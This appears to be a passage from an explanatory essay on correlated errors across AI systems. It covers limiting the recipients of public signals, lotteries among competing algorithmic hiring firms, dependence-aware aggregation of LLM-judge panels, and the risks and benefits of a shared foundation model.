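| Who receives the bulletin | Recipients' squared error | Other traders' squared error | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 4 | 4 |
| 56% of traders | 3.4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Everyone | 5 | – | 5 |

Traders who don't receive the bulletin forecast more accurately than they would if everyone received it, but they are still worse off because they are worse at matching the others. Under Morris and Shin's payoff formula, a trader left out scores −1.92 and a recipient scores −0.12, while every trader would score −1.25 if everyone received the bulletin. The authority could spread the loss by choosing different recipients each week, which would give each trader an average score of −0.92.

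Cornand and Heinemann also prove that if the authority can choose the number of recipients, it should make the signal as precise as it can. It should publish the signal to everyone if it is at least twice as precise as the private ones or if r is below one third. The importers have no coordination motive, so all of them should get the bulletin.

Limiting who receives the information fails if it leaks. Recipients may pass it on, or their trades may reveal it through prices. VoxEU's *Can central banks talk too much* notes that anything that makes it less widely known that a message is shared has the same effect as limiting its recipients, so a leak does less harm if traders cannot be sure who has seen the message. This result is a theorem about rational agents and may not apply to LLMs, which might not reason about who else has a document. To detect leaks, the authority could watch for products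 outside the chosen group whose forecasts begin to move with the bulletin.

Better private signals always help in this model, so they are a safer remedy when somebody can supply them. *Steering the Herd* shows that the supplier's goal matters. In its model, a planner that wants agents to choose correctly never gains by making their signals less precise, but one that wants them to make a particular choice sometimes deliberately reduces that precision.

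### Randomizing among competing decision-makers

Suppose four firms use the same algorithm to choose 50 people each to interview from the same 200 applicants. They all interview the same 50, and 150 people get no interview. Suppose instead that each firm interviews the top 25 and fills the other 25 places by its own lottery among the next 50 applicants. Each person in that group has an even chance at each firm, so about three of them get no interview at any firm, and the total with no interview falls to about 128.

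Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries of this kind, with better odds for stronger candidates. They argue that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should still have some chance of getting it, especially when the algorithm's ranking is uncertain. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, randomizing lowered the expected value of the people chosen by about 2% and reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

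They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, using ordinary prediction models rather than LLMs. The aim was to give scarce assistance to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery near the cutoff reduced the value of the selection by 0.8%. They also tried training the model 11 times on different samples and holding a lottery only for people on whom the versions disagreed. For one type of model, 64.1% of the people chosen this way remained unemployed, compared with 64.3% without a lottery and 63.7% with an equally large lottery near the cutoff.

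Under a lottery, people just above the old cutoff lose a guaranteed place, while people just below it gain a chance of being selected. Firms make slightly worse choices. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries for criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be judged on its own. They also consider the objection that a lottery between someone with a 99% chance of surviving and someone with a 1% chance would be deeply unfair, so they suggest leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the lottery.

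Each of the four firms must run its own lottery, because if one vendor ran a single lottery for all of them, the same people would still miss every interview. The sign of this problem would be a persistently high number of people rejected everywhere. If the goal is better hiring, a pooled algorithm may do more, as it did in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, but rivals would have to share their scores.

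### Reweighting a panel that cannot change

Sometimes the analyst has to work with the answers already collected. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, and four copies of it answer yes while an equally accurate independent judge answers no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, treating all five answers as independent gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of yes. But if the copies always give the same answer, they supply only one judge's evidence, and the true odds are even.

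*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for dependence between judges by estimating how strongly each pair tends to vote together. If this tendency is equally strong whatever the right answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. If it depends on the right answer, how much the judges agree is also evidence about the answer. In an extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, but the judges vote as a block only when it is yes. The votes are then uninformative under a rule that assumes independence, however many there are, while a rule that accounts for block voting becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. The paper's method outperformed the classical rules on three tasks with six LLM judges.

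For numerical scores, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates patterns due to hidden factors that affect many judges at once from those due to direct ties between particular judges. It assumes that the strongest hidden factor is the quality of the answers and treats the others, such as a preference for long answers, as distractions. The final score weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor. On six scoring datasets, this reduced the average error by 5% to 33% compared with a plain average. The largest reduction compared with a majority vote was 26.8%.

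The method's main weakness is its assumption about the strongest factor. If all the judges favour long answers more strongly than good ones, its scores will reflect length rather than quality. On one set of preference questions, the same version of CARE was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a plain average and 70% for a second version of CARE. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Kohli's results with larger models were less encouraging, since stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

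Even ideal weights cannot recover information that none of the judges has. Turkmen and colleagues derive the lowest possible error rate for an unlimited number of equally accurate models:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where e is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. With e = 25% and ρ = 0.55, the average for their medical questions, the group would still be wrong 18% of the time.

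Reweighting takes little computing, but the analyst should also pay people to rate a sample of answers and use the ratings to check whether the supposed quality factor tracks quality. If the new weights do no better than a plain average on that sample, or change greatly from one half of the data to the other, the analyst should go back to the plain average.

### Leaving a common foundation alone

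A common foundation may be the best choice available. The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on every test, and replacing one strong model with several weaker ones may lose more in accuracy than it gains in independence. Someone also has to test, secure and pay for every extra system, while the benefit depends on a difference in errors that may disappear with the next upgrade.

One foundation is also easier to examine; researchers were able to study 156 employers through a single hiring vendor, for example. A repair to the foundation can reach every product built on it. If the developer halved the eight-day error in the importers' base model, the importers' typical error would fall from 6.6 to 3.7 days once all ten products adopted the new version. If the products used ten unrelated base models, each model would have to be investigated separately.

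A bad update would spread in the same way. The importers could limit that risk by having two products adopt each new version first and comparing their forecasts with those of the other eight for a month. They should also keep at least one outside check, such as satellite tracking, because a shared error is hard to find without a source that doesn't share it.

Keeping the foundation is most reasonable when its errors are small, people can reverse the resulting decisions, and the alternatives would fail on the same cases. It is much harder to justify where one more failure would bankrupt an insurer or shut down a hospital. If the danger is that many agents act at once, the better remedy may be to give them different rules for acting and make them act more slowly. In the simulated market of AI-managed savings, this reduced extreme losses, while adding providers did not.

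| Diagnosis | Remedy | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common error | Add a member with a low measured correlation | Whoever buys the extra system |
| Copying | Count answers given before discussion | Users, who lose some corrections |
| Coordination motive with no common benefit | Reward accuracy | Firms that profit from guessing rivals' moves |
| Noisy public signal and a strong coordination motive | Improve the signal or limit its recipients | The publisher, or the agents left out |
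| Rivals reject the same people | Separate lotteries near the cutoff, or a pooled score | People just above the cutoff, or firms that share scores |
| Dependent votes from a fixed panel | Correlation-aware weights, checked against human ratings | The analyst |
| Many agents act on the same trigger | Vary and slow the rules for acting | Users who need to act quickly |
| Shared foundation clearly better than the alternatives | Keep it, stage updates and retain an outside check | Everyone, if a shared error gets through |
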